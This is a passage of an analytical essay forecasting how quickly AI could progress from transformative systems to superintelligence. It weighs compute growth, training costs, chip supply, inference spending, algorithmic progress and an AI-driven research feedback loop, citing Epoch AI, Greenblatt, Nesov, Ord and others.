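The largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power has grown more slowly than Davidson expected. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so if training compute keeps to its trend of growing fivefold a year, the share rises about 1.7-fold a year. World spending has grown much faster than the 26% a year he assumed (a doubling every three years). The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. Training runs have therefore grown quickly without using up the room to raise their share as fast as they otherwise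 would have.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to social media recommendation systems. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

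OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If four or five companies grow this way, they can't keep outgrowing the world's total for as long.

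### Redirecting chips that already exist

A laboratory can scale up its final training runs somewhat by reallocating compute it already has. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. By raising its share to 32%, OpenAI could have increased its final training compute 3.3-fold without buying more chips. It would have had to give up a quarter of its other research compute, which includes the experiments that show researchers how to train the large model well.

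A company could scale further by putting all its chips on one run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it had used them all for one three-month training run, and stopped serving customers and doing other research, the run would have used about 15 times as much compute as Grok 4's. So one company may be able to close a tenfold compute gap almost immediately, if the first transformative run used only a small part of its chips. This is the strongest support the compute figures give for a smooth and short takeoff.

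Beyond that, a laboratory needs other companies' chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The price may include a large premium, but the deal shows that a competitor will rent out a whole data centre for a high enough price. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. They would probably rise much further during a takeoff, when every laboratory would be bidding for the same chips.

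### What Greenblatt's example would cost

Greenblatt's illustrative runs, $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP for transformative AI and $10^{34}$ for superintelligence, are nowhere near cheap. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. For $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, that works out at about $10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar. The first run would therefore cost

$$\frac{3\times10^{33}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{18}\ \text{FLOP per dollar}} = \$3\times10^{15},$$

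or $3 quadrillion, between 25 and 30 times what the whole world produces in a year. The second would cost $10 quadrillion.

For $100 billion to pay for the first run, compute would have to become 30,000 times cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, this takes

$$\frac{\ln 30{,}000}{\ln 1.49} \approx 26\ \text{years},$$

so the run would become affordable around 2051. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 36% to 66% a year, which gives anything from 20 to 34 years. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, had performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years. At that rate it would take 37.

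Greenblatt's one-year interval looks affordable if the first run costs $100 billion. The second run needs 3.3 times the compute, but a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute a year later, so the run costs about $220 billion, or about 0.2% of the world's current output.

Davidson thought that spending on the largest run might eventually reach about 1% of world output, which is a little over $1 trillion today. Spending that much would make the first run possible about six years earlier, but spending could not then rise further for the second. With only the chips improving, the 3.3-fold gap would take three years to close instead of one. Other things being equal, spending more to reach transformative AI sooner therefore lengthens the wait between transformative AI and superintelligence.

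These numbers were only illustrative. Since Greenblatt thought superintelligence was pretty likely before 2029, his forecast implies it needs far less than $10^{34}$ FLOP of physical compute. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, $100 billion buys $10^{29}$ FLOP, 200 times what Grok 4 used. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run will pass $100 billion around the end of 2029, with about $5\times10^{29}$ FLOP. Transformative AI would meet Greenblatt's condition if it came before then.

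Costs may be growing more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive run to date, and finds that by July 2026 the record was only about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. At that rate, costs roughly double each year, and the $100 billion run would come in about 2034. The slower growth could be real, or it could reflect the lack of public figures for recent models.

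It also matters whether the $100 billion pays for a training run or for the whole cluster. The Grok 4 figure covers only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Somebody has to buy the whole cluster first, which costs many times more, although the owner can use it for other things afterwards. A $10 billion run may need a $100 billion cluster, and investors have to provide the larger sum.

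### Where things stood in late 2026

Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep raising spending after that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors.

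AI companies' budgets are still small enough to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, Anthropic's total compute spending would reach $100 billion a year in 2027, and a single training run would still be a fraction of that. Compute will therefore probably remain cheap in Greenblatt's sense for the next few years.

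The supply of chips is growing more slowly than these budgets. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Supply can also jump. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because it shipped about 65% more chips and they were about 20% more powerful on average.

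An earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Making the processor itself wasn't a bottleneck then, but chip factories could become the main limit later. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of factory capacity, so production could rise less than sevenfold before AI used all of it and the world needed new factories. If AI's use of that capacity grows 1.65-fold a year, as one LessWrong commenter estimated, this would happen in early 2029.

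Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest known data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of a bit over twofold a year, though someone else may build a larger site before then.

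A site of this size needs about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a million American homes use, and Epoch AI finds that one takes about 2.1 years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025, and expects to have more than ten in 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year in the previous two years.

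If the takeoff lasts less than a year, a data centre ordered after the first transformative system appears will not be finished before superintelligence arrives. All growth in compute during the takeoff has to come from existing chips and from sites that were already under construction when it began. Earlier investment therefore largely determines how fast compute can grow, and a company that was already building five times its current capacity could expand much more than one that had waited for proof.

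### Will growth slow before transformative AI arrives?

Epoch AI's forecasts are mixed. Its trends page suggests that the growth in training compute and cost will continue through 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected in 2024 that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of $9\times10^{29}$ FLOP (range $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$), even after subtracting those that go to competing laboratories and customers. The central estimate is about 1,800 times the compute used for Grok 4. If chips improve at their current rate until 2030, a run of that size would cost around $120 billion, close to Greenblatt's threshold.

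That projection is about what chip supply allows, but investors may not want to scale that far. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors would scale in steps because the returns are uncertain. They would invest some money, deploy the resulting products and see how much those earned before deciding whether to invest more. Larger projects take longer to finish, so each cycle would take longer than the last. This would slow compute growth well before chips ran out.

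By May 2026, Epoch AI expected the top laboratories to be using most of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, they could keep increasing their compute fourfold a year only if the world more than doubled its capital spending on AI every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, since even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

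Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), put a date and a speed on the slowdown. He compared the systems that companies used or planned for training:

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | $7\times10^{18}$ | |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | $10^{20}$ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | $1.1\times10^{21}$ | $22–28 billion |
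| 2028 | Projection | $1.5\times10^{22}$ | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770 billion |

Computing power grows about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, and spending on it grows 2.35-fold a year from 2024. Nesov thinks spending $140 billion is borderline plausible, but that nobody will spend $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If funding then stops rising, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028.

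The first part of this forecast has held up so far, since Colossus 2 has more computing power than Nesov expected of the 2026 system. But his projection for 2028 is equivalent to about 15 million H100s, four times what Meta plans for Hyperion. To stay on the trend, a company would probably have to train across several sites or build one that nobody has yet announced.

A commenter thought Nesov made the slowdown too severe. The commenter multiplied improvements in computing power per square millimetre of chip by growth in chip production and growth in the share of chips used in one training run, rather than starting from money as Nesov did. This gives about the same current growth rate as Nesov's method, but compute still grows 1.56-fold per year after the slowdown. Part of the disagreement is about Nvidia's profit margins, which could collapse if demand weakened, making compute much cheaper.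 Nesov replied that removing the margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would shorten his 22 years by less than three.

For a short takeoff, however, a one-off gain may be what matters. Cutting costs by 60% buys 2.5 times the compute for the same money, which covers most of a 3.3-fold gap. But margins fall when demand weakens, and a system that had just begun to transform the economy would increase demand, so the cut may not come when it is needed.

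Greenblatt broadly agreed with Nesov. He expects compute scaling to slow by around 2029 because of limited investment or factory capacity, but thinks AI progress would not visibly slow for another two or three years. Companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and they would still be finding better algorithms with the chips they have.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord predicts an earlier slowdown, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a little in 2026. His reasons mostly concern how much models improve with more compute. He thinks that laboratories can increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pretraining, and roughly tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 showed that they can afford a training run of that size. Beyond that point, further gains get expensive. Ord's slowdown could therefore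 happen even if compute kept growing fivefold a year. Nesov's is a slowdown in compute growth itself, so it could happen even if each tenfold increase improved models as much as before. If both happened, takeoff would take longer than with either alone.

Funding for compute may continue to grow because, OpenAI argues, more compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter of 2026, which supports this argument. One participant in the discussion with Ord objected that an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be only twice as valuable, which wouldn't cover compute costs that more than double. But the participant also thought this objection was too simple, because an AI's value might rise faster than the length of the tasks it can do.

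The slowdowns that Nesov and Epoch AI forecast both assume that AI will not have transformed the economy by the end of the decade. If a transformative system does arrive, money is the constraint most likely to loosen, because investors who doubted the returns can now see them, but factories and power plants will still take years to build. A takeoff that starts in 2028 could therefore still cross a small gap quickly by using large investments, spare factory capacity and other industries' chips. If takeoff starts in 2035, after several years at the ceiling, the top laboratories will probably already be using most of the world's AI chips and would need new factories almost immediately.

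### Paying more for each answer

A laboratory can also use more compute on each answer. This requires no new training run, so the laboratory could do it the same afternoon. Ord's earlier comparison implies that 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times the pretraining compute. On that basis, a model that used about six times as much compute per answer would match one trained with 3.3 times as much compute.

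This could shorten takeoff because cost matters more at its start than at its end. An AI that costs more than the people it replaces won't transform much, so the first transformative system has to be reasonably cheap to run. By Greenblatt's definition, the interval ends once superintelligence exists, however expensive it is to run. It would end, for example, if a laboratory could get superintelligent answers from a system by spending a thousand times the usual amount on each one.

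Longer thinking helps only up to a point. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), examines a METR chart of how the length of software task a model can complete rises with the money spent running it. Every model eventually levels off. Ord marks the point where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the task by only 1%, and past it more inference is nearly useless. So longer thinking can bring superintelligence sooner only if the model's plateau is high enough, and raising the plateau takes more training.

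He also calculates what each model costs per hour of human work, dividing its cost for a task by the time the task would take a person. A person costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 costs $40. Costs rise steeply as tasks approach the limit of a model's ability. Grok 4 reaches $13 an hour where its plateau begins. GPT-5 goes from about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 for two-hour tasks. o3 costs $350 an hour for the longest tasks it can manage, and it fails half of them.

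Models that can do longer tasks also tend to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that the best performance may soon be impractically expensive when it first appears, and that the performance available for everyday use will fall further and further behind it. He calls the evidence moderate. It comes from a handful of models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may be several times too high.

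In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that such costs don't stay high, because the price of any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. It falls because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer words, and chips and software improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. A job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later if the price fell tenfold a year.

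Epoch AI adds that the decline might slow. Small models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to do complicated work no matter how well it is trained.

Greenblatt disputes part of Ord's case on other grounds. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a longer task naturally takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. On this view, only a rise in cost as a fraction of what a person would charge counts as inference scaling. If a new model can do longer tasks at the same low fraction, it has improved while remaining as competitive with human labour. This seems right, and Ord's hourly rates already adjust for the length of the task. It is still disputed how much of the recent progress came at a higher hourly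 rate.

Epoch AI's argument probably holds over a decade, since almost any initial price becomes affordable when prices fall this fast, but it is much weaker for a short takeoff. Suppose the first superintelligent system costs 100 times as much per hour as the experts it outperforms. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, the system will match their price after two to three years. A takeoff of less than a year would end while the system still cost more than the experts.

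Such a system can be important even if high prices limit how many people can use it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility, but leaves it open, that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 one can't. If so, the first buyers would be the laboratories, which already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute and could buy 10,000 such answers for $1 billion. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves a product for customers from inference that a laboratory uses to train its next model. The second kind needs no customers, and it turns expensive answers into training data for a system that may give the same answers for less.

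## Whether scaling alone is enough, or better algorithms must do part of the work

In the strictest sense, "scaling alone" means that the algorithms do not change during the interval and all progress comes from physical compute. It can also mean that human researchers keep improving the algorithms at their usual pace while compute grows. The broadest sense allows everything except a *software feedback loop*, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce the next AI systems. Investors could still rush to fund data centres, AI could help design better chips, and laboratories could hire more researchers.

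Even without the software loop, AI can speed up its own progress by earning revenue that pays for more chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also models this revenue loop but leaves it out of the main calculation, partly because its effects through the wider economy will be slower.

The interval formula applies to each sense of "alone", with a different growth rate. For frozen algorithms, the table uses the trend in physical compute since 2020, fivefold a year. For human research at the usual pace, it uses Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The broadest sense assumes that physical compute grows tenfold a year while people triple the efficiency of the algorithms. The widest gap, 100,000-fold, is between the best human and superintelligence at Greenblatt's central guess of 1.2 standard deviations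 per order of magnitude.

| What "alone" allows | Yearly growth | 3.3-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute only | 5-fold | 9 months | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Human research at the usual pace | 15-fold | 5 months | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Everything except the software loop | 30-fold | 4 months | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |

The bottom right figure is optimistic, since nobody could keep physical compute growing tenfold a year for that long. So whichever sense of "alone" is used, takeoff is long if the gap is wide and short if it is 3.3-fold.

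Greenblatt's example in effect holds algorithms fixed, because he counted bare-metal FLOP. But better algorithms alone could close a gap that small. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the requirement for superintelligence falls from $10^{34}$ FLOP to $3\times10^{33}$ in about 13 months. The laboratory could then train a superintelligence with the same amount of compute that produced the first transformative system.

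### How much of the growth comes from algorithms

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and physical compute fivefold, better algorithms supply the remaining factor of three, or about 40% of the growth on a log scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates close to this, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 6 to 8 months, a gain of 2.8-fold to fourfold a year.

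Other estimates differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

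| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 23% |
| Implied by Greenblatt's 15-fold | All improvements | 3-fold | 41% |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 59% (30% to 71%) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 63% to 72% |

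The last column assumes fivefold growth in physical compute. At Ho's best guess, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, and closing a 100-fold gap would take 14 months with human research alone.

The estimates are this uncertain because researchers mostly infer them from released models, whose training compute is often unknown. Ho's earlier estimate also assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given time, which is false. He reports that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

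The highest figures also measure something less relevant to takeoff, which depends on what the best system can do. MIRI's analysis follows models that reach an existing level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. *GATE* allows that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they improve the best systems. This can happen through *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites a distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, but it didn't surpass the larger model.

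Better data makes it even harder to separate the contributions of scaling and algorithms. At Ho's tenfold rate, algorithms would have become a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that the models' designs differ enough to explain this, and suspects that most of the gain came from better training data. Laboratories pay experts for some of that data and generate more by running their own models. So a laboratory that stopped improving its algorithms could still use extra compute to produce better data, and some of the gains now credited to algorithms would continue.

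In Davidson's toy model, software improves by 31% a year, compounded continuously, or 0.13 orders of magnitude. Without that improvement, growth falls from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.57 while the largest run's share of the world's chips is rising, and from 0.4 to 0.27 afterwards. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes about 11 years to cross instead of 8. The 3.3-fold gap takes 11 months instead of 9, because most of the remaining growth comes from the rising share of chips. Davidson deliberately chose a low figure for software. At the threefold annual gain implied by Greenblatt's estimate, software would add almost half an order of magnitude a year, and freezing it would matter much more.

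### Gains that appear only at large scale

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a small model, it should also halve the compute needed for a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the largest gains.

They trained small transformers with one modern feature removed at a time and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most features saved less than half the compute. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the type of neural network it replaced in language modelling. Together, all the changes since the LSTM made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

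These figures come from very small training runs. When the team increased the compute, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew. Epoch AI reports that it was 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26-fold at $3\times10^{16}$. At that rate, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. If the trend continued and compute grew fivefold a year, measured algorithmic progress would be nearly twofold a year even if nobody invented anything.

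Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a change in how developers split compute between bigger models and more data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. All other improvements account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

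This means that freezing algorithms limits progress less than the split suggests, because part of the measured gain comes from training bigger models. It also means that human research may add less than it seems to. Suppose measured efficiency triples each year, but a factor of two comes from scaling up old inventions, so new ones contribute only a factor of 1.5. Relative to today's algorithms, effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and closing a 100-fold gap takes 2.3 years instead of 1.7.

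Compute also limits the search for new algorithms, because a method that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small-scale test. If compute grew more slowly, such methods would therefore be harder to discover as well as less useful.

The evidence for this is thin. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Hardly anyone has studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the difference. The experiments also leave out better data and the training that teaches models to reason.

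Cunningham and colleagues consider the result conclusive, which seems too strong for models this small. Ho thinks scale and data are both important. He points out that AI improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### The software feedback loop

If the gap is wide, takeoff could still be short if AI takes over AI research. Davidson's forecast of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence depends mainly on this. He expected AGI to multiply the effort on software research more than tenfold, and algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If progress sped up in proportion, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a gain of about 1,000-fold.

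Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion for long, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, ask whether the feedback can outrun these diminishing returns. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose that doubling software efficiency also doubles the AI research workforce on the same chips. The time each doubling takes then changes by a factor of

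$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

from one doubling to the next. If $r$ is 1.25, Davidson's estimate in 2023, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes 19% longer and the acceleration dies out.

Eth and Davidson conclude that $r$ is probably above one, because software has improved faster than the research workforce has grown. If so, they think AI that had automated all AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months on a fixed stock of chips. Ho reports that published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one. He adds that many of them assume software improves only threefold a year, and that faster improvement would make an explosion more likely.

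In his note for Redwood Research, Greenblatt's median estimate is that better software would add 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after full automation, or about five years of progress at the normal rate. He imagines 20,000 AI researchers, each nearly as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, together doing the work of a million people. By his figures, the gain would take them from slightly below the best humans to about 6 standard deviations above. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, it would take eight and a half years to grow by the same factor.

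According to Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project expects 18 months between its Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan models this period with the growth equation from *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which AI makes research ten times as productive by the end, and assumes that compute quadruples every year.

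Changing one assumption at a time in Gan's equations shows how much each contributes. If research productivity stays at its starting level, the period lasts 30 months instead of 18. If productivity rises but compute stays fixed, it lasts 32 months. If neither grows, it lasts nearly seven years. Growth in compute therefore matters about as much as the feedback does. But even with productivity held at its starting level, AI still helps, because the Automated Coder already writes all the code at the start. The comparison also depends on numbers Gan chose to match the AI Futures Project's judgments.

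### Could compute hold the loop back?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory gets a million new researchers but no new chips, most of them may end up waiting for experiments. A standard way to model this is

$$\text{pace} = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $E$ is compute for experiments, both relative to today. When $\rho$ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. With $E$ fixed at 1, even unlimited labour can raise the pace by at most a factor of $2^{-1/\rho}$. The limit is 5.7 if $\rho$ is −0.4, but 32 if it is −0.2.

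Whether Greenblatt's forecast is plausible depends on both this limit and how fast software improves without AI. If people triple software's efficiency each year, AI has to speed research up nearly 13-fold to gain 6 orders of magnitude in a year, which a limit of 5.7 rules out. If people improve efficiency tenfold each year, AI only has to speed research up sixfold, which is just above the limit.

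Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude relative to the number of researchers. Critics of the lower limit argue that if the two complemented each other this strongly, a shortage of researchers should have made extra chips almost worthless by now, yet laboratories still pay heavily for both. Defenders reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. That number has barely changed, because those runs have grown about as fast as the laboratories' total compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute.

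A thought experiment counts against the strictest limits. A company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff thought a tenth as fast and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, could still use more chips to run larger experiments or let a program search through designs. If labour and compute complemented each other as strongly as the strictest limits assume, those chips would be useless to it. Since extra compute can make up for some missing thought, the reverse is probably true as well, for instance because better thinking leads to better choices of experiment.

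Eth and Davidson also expect better algorithms to loosen the bottleneck by making experiments need less compute. They give the same answer to the objection that training each new generation takes months. More efficient algorithms can shorten training runs, though the resulting models will be less capable than if they had been trained for longer.

Scale-dependent algorithms are harder to get around. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

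$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms do nothing until compute catches up. A million AI researchers could then discover the ideal design for superintelligence and be unable to use it.

Researchers expected compute to keep growing, which may be why the algorithms they found suit large scales. If compute were fixed, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that get more out of smaller training runs, as university groups already do. Nobody knows whether they would find enough of them, because the leading laboratories have had growing compute throughout the past decade.

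The work may also be hard to divide. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, which argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can split up the work, coordinate and recombine the results. A small METR experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, suggests the same. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run.

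### Is the loop already running?

AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of Anthropic's measures. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, the model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

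The comparison of decisions is the most interesting of these, because choosing what to try is harder to automate than writing code. The code figure counts lines, and programmers can write any number of lines without getting closer to a better model. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported only a 1.4- to twofold gain.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that researchers think the coding is worth the experiments they give up for it, but it measures how much AI the company uses, not how much faster research goes. Epoch AI instead measured output in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that took very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

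None of this has yet doubled the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a sustained period. The frontier has kept rising by about 14 points a year, and Anthropic's models have stayed close to that trend, gaining 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if

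$$r\times u\times s>1.$$

Here $r$ is again the return to research, $u$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and $s$ is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold, one unit on a natural log scale. They set $r$ to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $s$ at 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in efficiency adds about 15 points. With these values, $u$ has to exceed about 15%.

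To estimate $u$, they assume that AI gave engineers no net help in February 2025 and accept Anthropic's reported fourfold gain as accurate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research depends on chips as well as engineers, so the true value of $u$ is probably even lower.

The conclusion is sensitive to both inputs, however. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, $r$ rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate for $u$. If AI has only doubled productivity, $u$ is about 4%, which is below the threshold in either case. The 9% is also an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, $u$ would be 17% per point over those points, and the loop would already sustain itself. The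 calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop was weak for most of this period, but poor evidence of how strong it is now.

Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee superintelligence either. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing but can't improve the other. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and the acceleration stops. AI might also improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as mathematics and optimising code, without becoming much better at tasks that computers can't easily score. The acceleration in AI research would then be self-sustaining but could still stop short of superintelligence.

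### Telling the two kinds of short takeoff apart

The clearest sign of the software loop would be faster improvement among models trained with the same physical compute. Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 30 points in a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, effective compute has grown 100-fold. If the largest training run grew 33-fold, algorithms contributed their usual factor of three, and most of the gain came from scaling. If the run grew only fivefold, better algorithms and data contributed a factor of 20, much more than people have usually achieved.

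This test requires figures that laboratories no longer publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps research. A company could give half its research teams the newest model and the other half the previous one, then compare the two groups' progress.

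The timing of gains would also help distinguish a takeoff by scaling from one driven by better software. In a takeoff by scaling, equal gains take equal time while compute grows steadily, and longer when its growth slows, so a late data centre delays the next big improvement. If the software loop sustains itself, each equal gain takes less time than the last, even when the laboratory adds no chips.

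The effects of scaling and better algorithms will be harder to separate if both happen at once. This is likely, since a laboratory with a transformative system is unlikely to stop buying chips while AI improves its algorithms. Some of the gains from added compute would then be attributed to methods that work only at large scale. To measure how much, a laboratory could train a model with last year's algorithms and data on this year's largest cluster and compare it with the new model. Because this would be extremely expensive and produce a worse model, laboratories are more likely to try it at smaller sizes, where the scale-dependent gains are hardest to see.

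## How much warning a smooth but short takeoff gives

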